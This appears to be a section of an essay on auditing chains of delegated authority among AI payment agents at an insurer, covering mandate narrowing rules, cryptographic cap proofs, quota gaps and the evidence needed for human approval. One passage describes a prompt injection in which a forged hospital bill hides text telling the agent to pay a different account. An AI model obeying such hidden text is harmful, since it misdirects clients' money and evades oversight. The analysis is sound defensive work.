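The insurer's agent may hand the payment to another company's agent, which calls a bank's software. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of authority in such systems: the human, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. Authority can branch and merge, so an auditor may have no single chain to follow.

*Mandato* has a rule for passing authority on. A mandate lists the permitted actions Σ, the conditions Γ and the period of validity *V*. A mandate derived from it, with Σ′, Γ′ and *V*′, is valid only if

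Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and *V*′ ⊆ *V*.

Each step may therefore permit fewer actions, add conditions or shorten the period, but it can't loosen earlier limits or drop a requirement for human confirmation. If the insurer lets its agent pay up to 10,000 euros in November, the agent may let the payment company's agent pay up to 8,000 euros in the first week of that month.

The auditor has to check every signature and every step. If a firm hides a mandate in the middle, the auditor can't tell whether that mandate widened the authority. But the firms may not have to reveal their caps. Each could sign a Pedersen commitment to its cap, and a range proof on the difference, here 2,000 euros, would show that the second cap isn't higher than the first.

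Limits on totals are harder to check. Suppose the insurer allows its agent to spend 10,000 euros a day in total, and the agent gives two sub-agents a daily limit of 10,000 each. Neither sub-agent has more authority than the original mandate allows, but together they can spend 20,000. An auditor who sees only one sub-agent's payments would find nothing wrong, so somebody has to add up the payments from both. *Mandato* lists how such quotas interact with delegation among its unsolved design questions.

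A valid chain also doesn't show why an agent acted. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the path of authority from the path of information. A forged hospital bill could contain hidden text that tells the agent to pay a different account. Every mandate would still be valid, and the payment could be within every limit. To find the cause, an auditor would need to see which document prompted the payment. That information is in the prompt text, the field the insurer least wants to disclose.

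When several firms are involved, each also controls its own records and can blame a step whose records another firm refuses to disclose. *Mandato* handles only agents under a single authority, and *Auditable Claims* leaves responsibility across delegating agents to future work. A contract could close part of this gap. The insurer would delegate only to firms that agree to the same stages of disclosure, and would take responsibility for any missing records. It makes sense to hold the insurer responsible because the client has a contract with it and may never have heard of the payment company.

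### Judgement and understanding

Some rules, such as "letters to clients must be fair", can't be checked by arithmetic. *Mandato* acknowledges that its constraints limit an agent's authority, not its judgement. The auditor therefore needs people to read the letters. These reviewers can work in a secure room, check the letters against the signed root, and sign a finding that refers to that root. The public then learns the finding without seeing the letters. Because reviewers may disagree about fairness, two should read the same letters independently, and the finding should include how often they differed.

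Approvals leave a record, but redaction can remove the details an auditor needs to check them. *Auditable Claims* proves that if a policy requires a person to approve the exact details of an action, and the independent records omit one of those details, no sound rule can support the claim that everyone followed the policy. Hiding the amount in an approval creates the same problem for the auditor, unless the insurer proves that the approved amount equals the amount paid, as it can prove that hidden claim numbers match.

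Even a complete approval doesn't show what the claims handler understood. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A log of clicks isn't evidence of either. Requiring more clicks could weaken oversight, because someone who has to approve every small action may stop reading. *Auditable Claims* suggests approving a defined batch of actions instead, which an auditor can still check.

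The insurer could record more about how people approve payments. *Mandato* would show the approver the relevant clause of the mandate next to the proposed action, and includes a plan to measure how long people take to confirm. The insurer could sign a hash of what was on the screen, along with the time the handler spent on it. If a handler approved 400 payments in a day, took a median of two seconds over each and refused none, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that the handler was exercising judgement. That pattern still wouldn't prove that the handler misunderstood entry 5. The auditor would have to ask the handler, who may not remember a year later.
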